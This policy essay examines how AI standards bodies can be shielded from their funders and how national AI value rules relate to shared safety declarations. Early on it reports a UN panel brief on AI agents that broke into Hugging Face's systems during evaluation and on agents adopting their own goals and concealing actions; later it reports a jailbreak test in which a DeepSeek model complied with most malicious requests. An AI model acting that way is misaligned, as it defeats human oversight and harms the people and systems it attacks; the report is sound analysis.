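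Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, also sits on the advisory board of Britain's Alignment Project, which has awarded a grant of up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit he founded. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, reports that the British government told the House of Lords that the board has no part in choosing grants. The government did not answer a question about which interests the board's members had declared. Kahl asks whether anyone checks how such roles affect one another, without accusing Bengio of anything.

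The dispute over the panel grew in September 2026. On the 21st, the panel published a brief about AI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) alleged in the British news outlet Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies the panel assessed. The article, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

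The UN had described its safeguards before this story appeared. According to the UN's *FAQ*, members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The UN doesn't review or approve the panel's findings. Kahl adds that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. These rules assume that some experts will have conflicts, so the UN can acknowledge them without conceding that they affected the panel's work. But outsiders can't judge how well the UN managed a conflict unless they can see what the member declared.

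In the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the September brief, the panel says the immediate lesson is that someone had neglected basic cybersecurity. Its graver concern is that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. Neither finding is favourable to OpenAI, so the brief is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that the alleged ties made the panel lenient towards the company.

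A critic could still suspect the panel's donors or members of influencing its choice of subjects. Some philanthropists who have funded AI companies also worry about losing control of AI, and they might welcome a UN panel that concentrated on that danger. In July, Tucker and colleagues noted that the preliminary report gave far more attention to the most advanced models and catastrophic risks than to the harms of existing systems. This emphasis matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Tucker and colleagues did not doubt those members' integrity, and catastrophic risks may well deserve the attention. But the panel had not explained how it ranked its subjects, so readers could not tell whether the emphasis came from the evidence or from the choice of members.

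## Which arrangements protect a standards body from those who fund it?

A standards body that has to take money from interested parties can still limit their influence. It can look for funders who are unable to stop paying, or for so many funders that none of them matters much. It can also keep funders away from the people who make its decisions. Nearly all the experience with these arrangements comes from outside AI, mostly from accounting, health and product safety.

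### Compulsory levies

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes US accounting rules, used to rely on sales of its publications and on donations from accounting firms and companies. After Enron collapsed, Section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced the donations with a yearly fee that companies with publicly traded shares must pay. The same section funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and writes auditing standards.

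Each body draws up a budget, and the fee covers it. The SEC, which reviews the fee, explains that it may not exceed the body's "recoverable budget expenses". Congress doesn't vote on the money each year. According to PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*, public companies and brokers share the PCAOB's fee, so most of the money comes from the audit firms' clients rather than the firms the board inspects. The first bills went to more than 8,500 companies. Just under two-thirds owed $1,000 or less, while the largest 1,000 owed 87% of the total, according to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*.

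FASB's two attempts to change the accounting for stock options are close to a before-and-after test of the levy. In the early 1990s FASB wanted companies to count the options they gave executives as an expense, which would have lowered reported profits. Companies lobbied hard against the plan, the Senate condemned it by 88 votes to 9 in 1994, and FASB backed down. Ten years later, with the levy in place, FASB tried again. The House voted to block most of the change, but the Senate didn't follow, and FASB adopted the rule in December 2004. The levy probably deserves only part of the credit, because the accounting scandals had also made it awkward for senators to side with companies.

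It gave FASB little protection from Congress itself. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of a House subcommittee warned FASB's chairman that Congress would act if the board did not relax its rules on valuing assets at market prices. FASB relaxed them three weeks later.

The PCAOB is vulnerable to the SEC, which has to approve its budget. *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (Ho, 2025) reports that in December 2025, after pressure from the SEC, the board voted to cut its 2026 spending by 9.4%, its chair's pay by 52% and other members' pay by 42%. In January 2026 the SEC approved the $362.1 million budget and a levy of $306.0 million, which was 18.4% lower than the year before (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, called this oversight a crucial check on the board and said that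 the levy "functions as a tax" (Auditor Liability Bulletin, 2026, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget*). He has a point, because somebody must stop a body with a guaranteed income from overspending, but whoever approves its budget gains much of the leverage that the payers lost.

A levy on the developers of the most advanced AI models would fall on a few companies, which could easily lobby together for a lower rate. Section 109 spreads the cost more widely by charging every large company that sells or uses high-risk AI.

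### Money promised in advance

A legislature can also commit money several years ahead, so that a body does not lose next year's budget over an unwelcome report. For decades, the US Congress approved funds two years early for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed federal money to radio and television stations. The aim was to protect broadcasters from political retaliation. In July 2025, after President Trump had accused public broadcasters of bias, Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already promised for the next two fiscal years. About a week later, the corporation announced that it would wind down. Advance funding forced politicians to cancel the money in a public vote instead of quietly leaving it out of a budget, but it could not stop a majority willing to vote that way publicly.

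Multi-year agreements can also run out. CEN and CENELEC's agreement with the European Commission ended on 31 December 2024, and CEN's *2025 Report to the European Commission* records no successor. The parties signed the 2025 operating grant, worth about €2.3 million, on 30 April, four months into the year. Nothing suggests that the Commission used the gap to press for anything, but a small body without savings might have been reluctant to disagree with its funder during those months.

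A standards body with an endowment doesn't need to seek renewals, because it owns the capital and lives on the returns. But endowments are expensive. If a body spends 4% of its capital each year, it needs $250 million to support a budget of $10 million. *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) estimates that US private foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, with roughly a third going to governance and policy. The endowment would therefore cost about two and a half times what those foundations gave to AI governance and policy in six years.

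Harris and Deb want philanthropies to set up an interim international AI institution immediately, because governments move too slowly. Deb is a managing director at the Omidyar Network, so he is proposing a role for his own profession. Speed is a reasonable argument for starting with grants, but an institution that depends on them has to please a funder at every renewal.

UL Standards & Engagement comes closer to having an endowment. This American non-profit writes product safety standards, including one for self-driving vehicles. In April 2024 it raised more than $900 million by selling some of its shares in UL Solutions, which earns money by testing products against safety standards. It no longer needs donors, but it kept control of UL Solutions, so it has a financial reason to favor standards that require a lot of testing.

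### Pooled money and private gifts

In a pooled fund, payers put money into one pot and the body decides how to spend it. The World Health Organization (WHO) collects its membership dues this way. Richer countries pay more, and no country's share may exceed 22%. But dues now provide less than a fifth of WHO's income. Most of the rest is earmarked voluntary gifts, which have no cap.

For years, polio eradication took a large part of WHO's budget because donors cared about it, while programmes on heart disease, cancer and diabetes, which kill far more people, struggled to find money. The donors may have been right about polio, and they shaped WHO's priorities without having to change its health guidelines.

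Under rules from 2016, WHO also accepts nothing from the tobacco or arms industries, and companies generally can't fund a project if they have a direct commercial interest in its outcome. An AI standards body could easily adopt the second rule, which would let a cloud company give to the general fund but not to a project on how governments should buy cloud services.

No one can make a country pay its dues to an international body the way a government can make a company pay a levy. In 2022 WHO's members agreed to raise their dues in stages until these covered half of the core budget. The United States, the largest donor, announced in January 2025 that it would leave, and members then approved a 2026–27 budget of $4.2 billion instead of the $5.3 billion first planned. The United States left a year later with dues unpaid.

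Another way to collect private money is through a separate foundation that supports a public agency. A bill introduced in Congress in 2024, the Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act, would have created a Foundation for Standards and Metrology to support NIST, but it expired with that Congress in January 2025. Such a foundation is attractive for an agency with a small budget because foundations can raise money and pay for outside experts faster than a government office can. In principle, it also separates donors from officials.

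The National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, has had such a foundation since the 1990s, but it has not always kept the agency separate from its donors. Alcohol companies pledged about two-thirds of the cost of a $100 million trial on whether a daily drink protects the heart. The agency ended the trial in 2018, after an internal investigation found that officials had sought money from the companies and that early planning had biased the study towards a favourable answer. The companies paid through the foundation, as required, but officials had already discussed the research with them. A foundation for NIST would need to control contact between officials and donors as well as payments.

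### When the largest funder leaves

Suppose a standards body spends $10 million a year and has $2.5 million in reserves. Its largest funder leaves, and the body neither finds a replacement nor cuts spending. The number of months its reserves last is 12 times the reserves, divided by the yearly income it lost.

| Funding mix (invented) | Largest funder pays | Yearly shortfall | Reserves last |
|---|---|---|---|
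| A ministry pays $7 million; sales bring in $3 million | $7 million | 70% of the budget | 4.3 months |
| Four donors pay $2.5 million each | $2.5 million | 25% | 12 months |
| A levy on 400 companies brings in $8 million; sales bring in $2 million | $400,000 | 4% | 75 months |

With the ministry's money gone, the body has until spring to find $7 million. It could cut $3 million of spending on the first day, which would make its reserves last seven and a half months, but it might lose a third of its staff. With four donors, it has a year to find another. Under the levy, losing the largest company, perhaps to bankruptcy, is only a minor problem.

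The gap between donor funding and levy funding almost disappears when many payers stop paying at once. If three of the four donors withdraw, the body's reserves last four months. A levy depends on the law that imposes it, and if the legislature repeals that law, the reserves last slightly less than four months.

Capping each donor's share also reduces the reserves a body needs. If finding a new funder takes a year, the body needs reserves equal to its largest annual contribution, which is $7 million for the body that depends on a ministry and $2.5 million for the one with four donors. Few funders like their grants to be held in reserve, so the smaller amount is easier to raise.

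### Rules for the people who decide

Funders have less influence over a standard if they can't turn their money into votes. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards developers, limits how much of a committee one kind of interest can hold. Under this *balance rule*, no interest category should have a majority of the members, or more than a third if the standard concerns safety. Typical categories are producers, users and people with a general interest.

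These limits are hard to apply because people must first be sorted into categories. On Corporate Europe Observatory's list for Europe's AI committee, companies alone would exceed the one-third limit but not the majority limit, while companies and consultancies together would exceed both. A committee that counts consultants as a separate interest could therefore meet a majority limit it would otherwise exceed, regardless of who the consultants' clients are.

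A balanced committee's decisions also need protection when they go to a vote of the wider membership. In the steel conduit case, an expert panel had approved the plastic pipe before Allied Tube brought in new members to vote at the meeting. The National Fire Protection Association now requires people to have been members for 180 days, up from 30, before they can vote at such a meeting. This makes last-minute recruiting pointless, but a company that plans half a year ahead can still recruit voters in time.

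If committee members disclosed their employers and clients, readers could see whether the committee's balance is real. According to a letter from the European Ombudsman, the European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that the AI committee's minutes could not go to the general public "for both personal data protection and copyright reasons". Data protection is a fair concern for people who joined on a promise of confidentiality, but a standards body could require new members to consent to publication before they take a seat.

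The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, works far more openly. It publishes its mailing lists, drafts and minutes, and authors normally state their affiliation. Employees of large technology companies still write many of the drafts, but anyone can count them and read the objections. Such openness would be hardest on consultants, some of whom have promised their clients secrecy and might give up their seats. That does not seem a great loss if the committee would otherwise not know whom they speak for.

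Cooling-off periods limit how soon staff can leave a standards body to work for the industry it oversees. The European Banking Authority drafts technical standards that bind European banks. In 2019 it allowed its executive director, Adam Farkas, to become head of a financial industry lobby group, subject to some restrictions. The European Ombudsman found in 2020 that this was maladministration and that the authority should have used its power to forbid the move. The written rule mattered less in this case than the authority's willingness to apply it to a senior colleague. The authority tightened its policy after the finding.

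In AI, a long ban on taking industry jobs after leaving a standards body could deter the people the body most needs. A researcher who might earn several times as much at a company is unlikely to accept a public salary followed by a year of unemployment. Paying people during the ban would solve this, but a poor country could not afford to do so for many staff.

Fixed terms are easy to adopt, but they need rules on dismissal. PCAOB members serve five-year terms, and the original law let the SEC remove them only for good cause. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010. In July 2025 SEC chair Paul Atkins asked the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, to resign, and she left that month. Appointment can matter as much as dismissal. Board members of Croatia's standards body serve four-year terms, according to CEN, but the economy ministry nominates three of the five.

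A duty to publish takes one more decision away from the funder. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the government's financial plans, must by law publish forecasts twice a year. In September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without asking for a forecast. The office had offered to produce one, but the law left the choice to ministers. A law passed in 2024 lets the office publish an assessment on its own initiative if a government again announces large enough measures without requesting a forecast. For an AI institute, a duty to publish "when the minister requests a report" would leave the same choice to the minister. It would be safer to require publication by a fixed deadline after each test, except for details that could help attackers.

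### Paying people to take part

A reserved seat doesn't help a group that can't afford to fill it. CEN reports that Bulgaria's standards body invited the country's best-known consumer organisation to join in 2025, but the organisation declined because it lacked the money.

The EU's approach is to fund organisations that represent consumers, the environment, workers and small businesses. On average, the European Commission gives €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS, €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. These grants total about €4.2 million a year and cover standards of every kind, from toys to AI. In 2025 ANEC followed 215 of CEN's technical and governing groups, ECOS 236, ETUC 58 and Small Business Standards 212. That works out to between about €3,500 and €7,800 per group,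 and the true figures are lower because the grants also pay for other work. At €400 a day, €7,800 pays for less than 20 days of an expert's time.

The grants have helped these organisations take part in standards work, and two of them hold leadership posts in the AI committee, but the grants don't give them a vote. Since 2017 the consumer, environmental and union groups have been able to submit a formal opinion on a draft, and Small Business Standards gained the same right in 2024. The committee must consider the opinion and reply, but it can still go ahead with the draft. CEN received 57 opinions in 2025, of which 15 were unfavourable. It would be useful to know how many of those 15 led to changes in the text.

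The grants also give the Commission leverage over these organisations, since EU money covers most of their costs of taking part in standards work. Some countries fund this work differently. The government and BSI both fund Britain's consumer network, which has existed since 1951 and supplies 50 representatives to standards work. An Austrian law set up a specialist agency in 2023 to represent consumers and people with disabilities.

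In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation that would strengthen the duty of European and national bodies to ensure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The business group SMEunited warned in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal could reduce small firms' role to supporting EU legislation. Two months later it joined two other groups in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) to ask for stronger representation. The proposal would also cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. In CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, ANEC cautioned that faster procedures must not weaken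 inclusiveness or transparency.

For poorer countries, the best precedent is the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards and is run by WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. From 2004 to 2015, its trust fund paid for more than 2,000 people from developing countries to attend meetings. Attendance improved, but delegates without a committee at home have little to say. The fund's successor, launched in 2016, therefore gives countries multi-year grants to build their own national systems. The donors are mostly governments that also trade in food, but their money goes through a common fund, so an exporting country doesn't choose which of its customers' officials attend.

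### Free access and the loss of sales

A court case over access to standards has put some of the standards bodies' sales income at risk. In 2018 two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overruled the Commission and gave the public free access to harmonised standards. Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money?* calls this a landmark decision.

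CEN's members can still sell standards because the Court left the copyright in place. But a company that can get a free copy from the Commission has less reason to buy one. Lewis and colleagues note that harmonised standards are among the documents in highest demand. If these standards bring in less money, a national body has less to spend on committees whose documents hardly anyone buys.

The loss could spread beyond Europe because many European standards reproduce international ones. ISO and the IEC sued the Commission in December 2024. They argue that it should have consulted them, considered separately whether the public interest extended to international standards, and assessed the possible harm to international relations (*Case T-631/24*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2025).

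CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC’s response to the Single Market Strategy* (2025) supports "free readability" together with continued copyright, a compromise between selling standards and giving them away. A parent or journalist could read a standard on a screen for free, while a manufacturer that wanted its own working copy would still pay. In March 2026 Guillaume Roty, who heads the Commission's standards policy unit, described free access and the system's sustainability as aims of the coming reform, according to highlights of a hearing published by EESC (2026), an EU advisory committee. The October proposal would create dedicated repositories for free access, but the European Parliament and the Council still have to examine it.

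If standards are free to read, a standards body's independence depends largely on who replaces the lost sales income. Higher membership fees would give large members more weight. Larger grants would tie CEN and CENELEC more closely to the Commission, which already pays part of their running costs and decides whether their standards gain legal effect. A small compulsory charge on companies that use harmonised standards would come closest to sales in spreading the funding across many payers. Free access is still worth having because volunteers can't criticise a standard they can't read, but it removes some of the income that least threatens a standards body's independence.

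### A second track for digital laws

Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, want to take some standards away from private bodies. Under their 2025 proposal, described in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, CEN, CENELEC and their telecommunications counterpart ETSI would keep standards that mainly make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety. The European Commission would oversee the drafting of the rest as common specifications. These would cover products that affect many groups in many settings, especially where people's interests clash with the provider's or where the right level of protection is politically contested.

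Yeung and Shaw reason that deciding how much discrimination a hiring system may produce is a political choice, unlike the shape of a plug, which a committee of engineers can settle without much public debate. They argue that the present process lets well-resourced companies weaken protection for everyone else. When it became clear in 2025 that the AI standards would miss their August deadline, Yeung saw an opportunity for the Commission to step in.

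The plan would make it easier to hold someone responsible, since voters have at least indirect influence over the Commission and none over a working group at CEN. But companies already lobby the Commission, and they would lobby it over these decisions too. National governments also put pressure on it, and a Commission that wanted to attract AI investment could write weak specifications faster than a divided committee could. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from the open process that Yeung and Shaw ask for, because putting the Commission in charge would do little by itself.

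Sorting standards into the two tracks would be difficult as well. A standard on testing the accuracy of hiring software looks technical, but it raises the question of whether the software must be equally accurate for every group of applicants. Yeung and Shaw left the exact criteria and procedures for further work. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, says that nobody has resolved who holds the copyright when common specifications draw on existing standards, and that specifications that departed from international standards could make trade harder.

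Yeung and Shaw would make common specifications the normal route for contested questions, but so far the Commission, in its October proposal, treats them as a "targeted fallback". A reasonable middle course is for the Commission to decide the contested value, such as which groups a fairness test must compare, and for the technical committee to work out how to measure it. ANEC's position is close to this. It wants standards to follow political decisions, and it wants a permanent team within the Commission to assess the standards.

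### What a small, poor country could afford

A country with little money can't endow an institute, pay researchers for a year of cooling off or send delegates to every committee. It can still afford a modest version of several of these arrangements. Suppose, with invented figures again, that its national standards body can spend $300,000 a year on AI:

- $150,000 pays three technical staff.
- $50,000 pays consumer, worker and academic experts for their time on committees.
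- $75,000 covers travel and a share of a testing team run jointly with neighbouring countries.
- $25,000 goes into reserves.

At least half of a standards body's income should come from taxes or a levy. Nigeria has shown that a levy is possible outside rich countries. From 2007 it charged larger telecoms companies, banks and insurers 1% of their profits to fund its information technology agency. A general levy on company profits replaced the charge in 2026, and a share of it still goes to the agency's fund. A country without such a levy could add a small amount to the licence fees telecoms companies already pay.

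Outside donors would put the rest into one fund, committing for several years at a time, and would not choose the topics. No outside donor would provide more than a quarter of the budget, or $75,000. After saving for three years, the body could lose its largest outside donor and still operate for a year. Some donors will refuse these terms, and the body may then have to accept an earmarked grant or go without the money. If it accepts, it should at least refuse money for a standard from a company that sells the product the standard covers.

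Rules for the director and committee members cost almost nothing. The body would list every gift and each committee member's employer and clients on its website. Its director would serve a fixed term, and a minister who dismissed the director early would have to give reasons in public. New members would wait six months before voting. No single interest would hold more than a third of the seats on a safety committee, except where nobody else has the expertise. The body would adopt most international standards unchanged and save its staff for the two or three that matter most to the people it serves, such as one on how AI systems handle local languages.

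Some parts of this package have better evidence than others. The advice to avoid depending on one payer and to limit earmarking has the strongest support, because WHO has experienced both problems on a large scale. The accounting bodies' history supports using a levy to protect against pressure from companies, but gives equally good reason to expect pressure from whoever approves the budget. The six-month wait responds to a documented abuse. Grants for participation have helped more people take part in Europe and at Codex, but it is much less certain that they changed the standards. The one-quarter cap and the size of the reserves are judgements about what is prudent, and the case for publishing employers and clients rests mostly on the trouble that secrecy has caused. Nobody has tried the whole package on an AI standards body in a poor country, where a minister who ignores the rules may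 face little opposition.

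## What do national value rules and shared safety rules require of AI systems?

A national standards body that adopts most international standards unchanged may still want its own rules about what AI systems can say. China's rules are the most detailed and include a test with pass marks. The United States sets conditions on the language models its government buys, and some Gulf states have shorter rules. Groups of governments and companies have also signed safety documents meant to apply across borders. The national and shared rules mostly deal with different subjects, so they directly contradict each other less often than one might expect from the political quarrels.

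### China's test for political content

Article 4 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The Communist Party officially lists twelve, including patriotism, equality, freedom and honesty. An engineer can't determine from this list whether a particular answer is acceptable. TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, therefore wrote more specific requirements. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes the draft requirements as supporting documents for the Measures. TC260 published the requirements in February 2024 as a technical document, TC260-003. A longer version became the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025.

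The "T" marks the standard as recommended rather than compulsory. But *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the English translation by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, shows that the standard supports the official registration of AI services, mainly those able to shape public opinion. Like EN 18286 in Europe, it gains force from the law it supports.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under the heading of socialist values, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and "harming the national image". Nine are kinds of discrimination, for example by gender, age or region. The rest cover commercial wrongs, violations of other people's rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Many of these risks would look ordinary in any country's rules.

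To test for the risks, a company builds three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Questions drawn for the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

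A chatbot that avoids politics altogether can't pass the last question bank. The bank must include questions about China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", and a model that refuses 16 out of 300 questions fails.

The test is strict on average but can be lenient on a single subject. Suppose a company includes only the minimum number of questions about separatism, which is 50 of the 2,000 in the main bank and 20 of the 500 that the model must refuse. A random test would then contain about 25 separatism questions from the main bank and 12 from the refusal set. A model that got all of these wrong and everything else right would score 97.5% and 96%, and pass both parts. Officials could still object under the Interim Measures.

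Companies including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek also helped draft the standard, together with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the more demanding parts, because competition among Chinese AI companies is fierce.

### American rules on "woke" AI

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. *Truth-seeking* means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* means it doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's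 answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued guidance that December. Agencies must put the two principles into their contracts and ask suppliers for documents such as a description of the model and a policy on acceptable use. Users must also have a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance includes no set of test questions and no pass mark, so a supplier can meet much of it by disclosing how it built and instructed its model.

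The order is much narrower than China's rule, since a company can sell any model to private customers. It is still a local alignment standard, even though truthfulness sounds universal, because it singles out one set of ideas as dogma, and a different administration would probably have picked another.

The White House also published an AI Action Plan that day, in which it asked NIST, the US standards agency, to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its framework for managing AI risk because it considered those subjects political. The framework is voluntary, but many companies use it.

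The plan also called for CAISI, as the US centre was then known, to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points. The centre published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025. It asked them politically sensitive questions and counted answers that repeated Chinese government narratives the centre judged inaccurate or misleading. The DeepSeek models gave such answers four times as often as the American models used for comparison. The centre ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models, so a filter on DeepSeek's website could not explain the difference.

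In a more conventional safety test from the same evaluation, testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This failing is separate from repeating a government's views, since a model that recites a government's position on Taiwan may still reliably refuse to help with a cyberattack, and one that doesn't recite it may agree to help.

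The political result is useful but one-sided. The centre tested only for Chinese government narratives, so it could not show whether American models repeat American government narratives. The White House had chosen the subject, which doesn't make the finding wrong, but a body free to choose its own subjects might have applied the same test to every country's models.

### Two rules from the Gulf

Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority published its *AI Ethics Principles* in 2023. Under one principle, AI systems should be based on fundamental human rights and cultural values. The document is voluntary and doesn't explain what a developer should do if the two conflict, for example when a user asks for advice about leaving Islam.

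In September 2025 the United Arab Emirates' Media Council announced that using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without prior approval breaks the country's media standards. The rule covers friendly pictures as well as insulting ones. An AI company could comply by blocking such images for users in the Emirates, or leave it to users to get approval.

The UAE also signed a call for tighter control of advanced AI a year later, so its government evidently saw no problem with having both.

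### What the joint safety documents ask for

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) appeared on 21 September, signed by leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Another country had joined by the next day. The signatories want companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify them, and bring states together when AI systems pass agreed levels of capability.

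Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November. Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to having a way to shut models down, even during training. The signatories also plan a common framework for evaluating advanced models, focused on cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

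The Paris Call gives developers a lot of discretion, since they promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the document lacks enforcement power. The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Much of the content of a document meant for everyone therefore depends on national bodies, and someone who controls such a body can weaken the promise in that country.

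The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, presents evidence on misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society. It describes safeguards but sets no rules and recommends no particular laws. Yoshua Bengio led the more than 100 experts who wrote it. More than 30 countries and international organisations backed it, including China, but the United States, which had backed the first edition, did not.

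The US, China and India also signed neither of the autumn documents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that Britain, France and Japan had not signed the September call when it came out. They did sign the Paris Call, while Germany and Spain signed only the September call. The Paris Call lacks the two leading AI countries and two of the largest AI developers, Google and Meta.

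The American absence reflects a policy. In his September speech to the UN General Assembly, Trump rejected a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Yet both the US and China had joined a statement for "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI at the New Delhi summit earlier in the year. The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* reports that 86 countries backed the statement, which contains no binding commitments. Governments seem willing to endorse safety in general but are more selective when a text mentions mandatory tests or a new institution.

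A country can also accept most of a document's content without signing it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a mostly Chinese group of experts co-led by a Cambridge researcher, recommends much the same measures as the Paris Call for the gravest risks: tests for dangerous capabilities before release, thresholds set in advance, and the option of shutting a system down. The report doesn't represent the Chinese government's views, but companies such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud contributed to it. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers are starting to agree on catastrophic dangers.

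Countries have put much less into practice than they have agreed to on paper. The World Internet Conference group assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

### Human rights as a common basis

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, is another candidate for a universal basis. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as a possible foundation for evaluating language models. Its articles protect civil and political freedoms, such as free expression, as well as economic and social rights, such as education. An AI standard based on it would cover far more than weapons and loss of control, and would apply, for example, to a chatbot that refuses to explain how to join a trade union.

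No country voted against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia and the Soviet Union. The declaration isn't a binding treaty. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is, but some countries aren't bound by it. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE haven't joined. The United States ratified it with a reservation to Article 20, which requires countries to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement. American free speech law protects some of what Article 20 would forbid.

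Samway and colleagues point out that rights can also conflict, for instance when one person's free expression exposes another's private life. The covenant lets governments restrict expression if a law provides for it and the restriction is necessary for a listed purpose, such as national security or public order. Protecting the national image is not a listed purpose. The UN committee that monitors the covenant has said that governments should not prohibit criticism of institutions such as the army.

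### Four ways the rules relate

It makes more sense to compare individual rules and ask whether one AI system could follow both than to rely on titles. A title doesn't show whether a rule is about local values or universal safety. For example, the Chinese word *ānquán* can mean either "safety" or "security", and GB/T 45654 uses it for problems ranging from pornography and separatism to software flaws.

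| Relation | A national rule | A shared rule | Can one system follow both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same demand | China: tell users the limitations of the service | Paris Call: disclose a model's limitations | Yes, largely with the same information |
| Same aim, different detail | China: repeat in-house safety tests after an important update | September call: test before release, with independent evaluation | Yes, by doing both kinds of test |
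| Extra local prohibition | China: do not harm the national image | None in the joint safety documents | Yes, by blocking more answers in China |
| Direct contradiction | China: do not give undisclosed software flaws to most foreign organisations | Proposals to share such flaws quickly across borders | Not without an exception |

When national and shared rules require the same thing, a company can satisfy both with little extra work. For example, it could write one account of what its model gets wrong and publish it on its Chinese homepage and in its international documentation.

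When national and shared rules have the same aim but differ in detail, meeting both takes extra work. The Chinese standard and the September call are both meant to catch unsafe behaviour before it does harm. But the Chinese test covers the content of answers, and its list of 31 risks doesn't name biological weapons, though the entries on terrorism and national security might cover them. An evaluator following the spirit of the Paris Call would test whether a model helps with such weapons and could ignore how it treats the national image, so a model can pass either test and fail the other.

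Protecting children is another shared aim. The Chinese standard requires services for minors to let guardians limit how long minors use them, and forbids selling minors paid services unsuited to their legal capacity. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reports a different emphasis at the Paris Peace Forum, where the audience heard that children must never be exposed to untested AI models. A company can both test its model and let guardians set time limits.

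An *extra local prohibition* makes a system less useful in one country without making it more dangerous. A chatbot that won't discuss a Chinese leader's mistakes can still refuse to design a virus. Whether such a ban conflicts with a "universal safety requirement" depends on whether that term includes human rights. The ban on harming the national image adds to the rules in the two autumn documents without contradicting them. But it would be very hard to justify under the covenant on civil and political rights, because it restricts expression for a purpose the covenant doesn't recognise.

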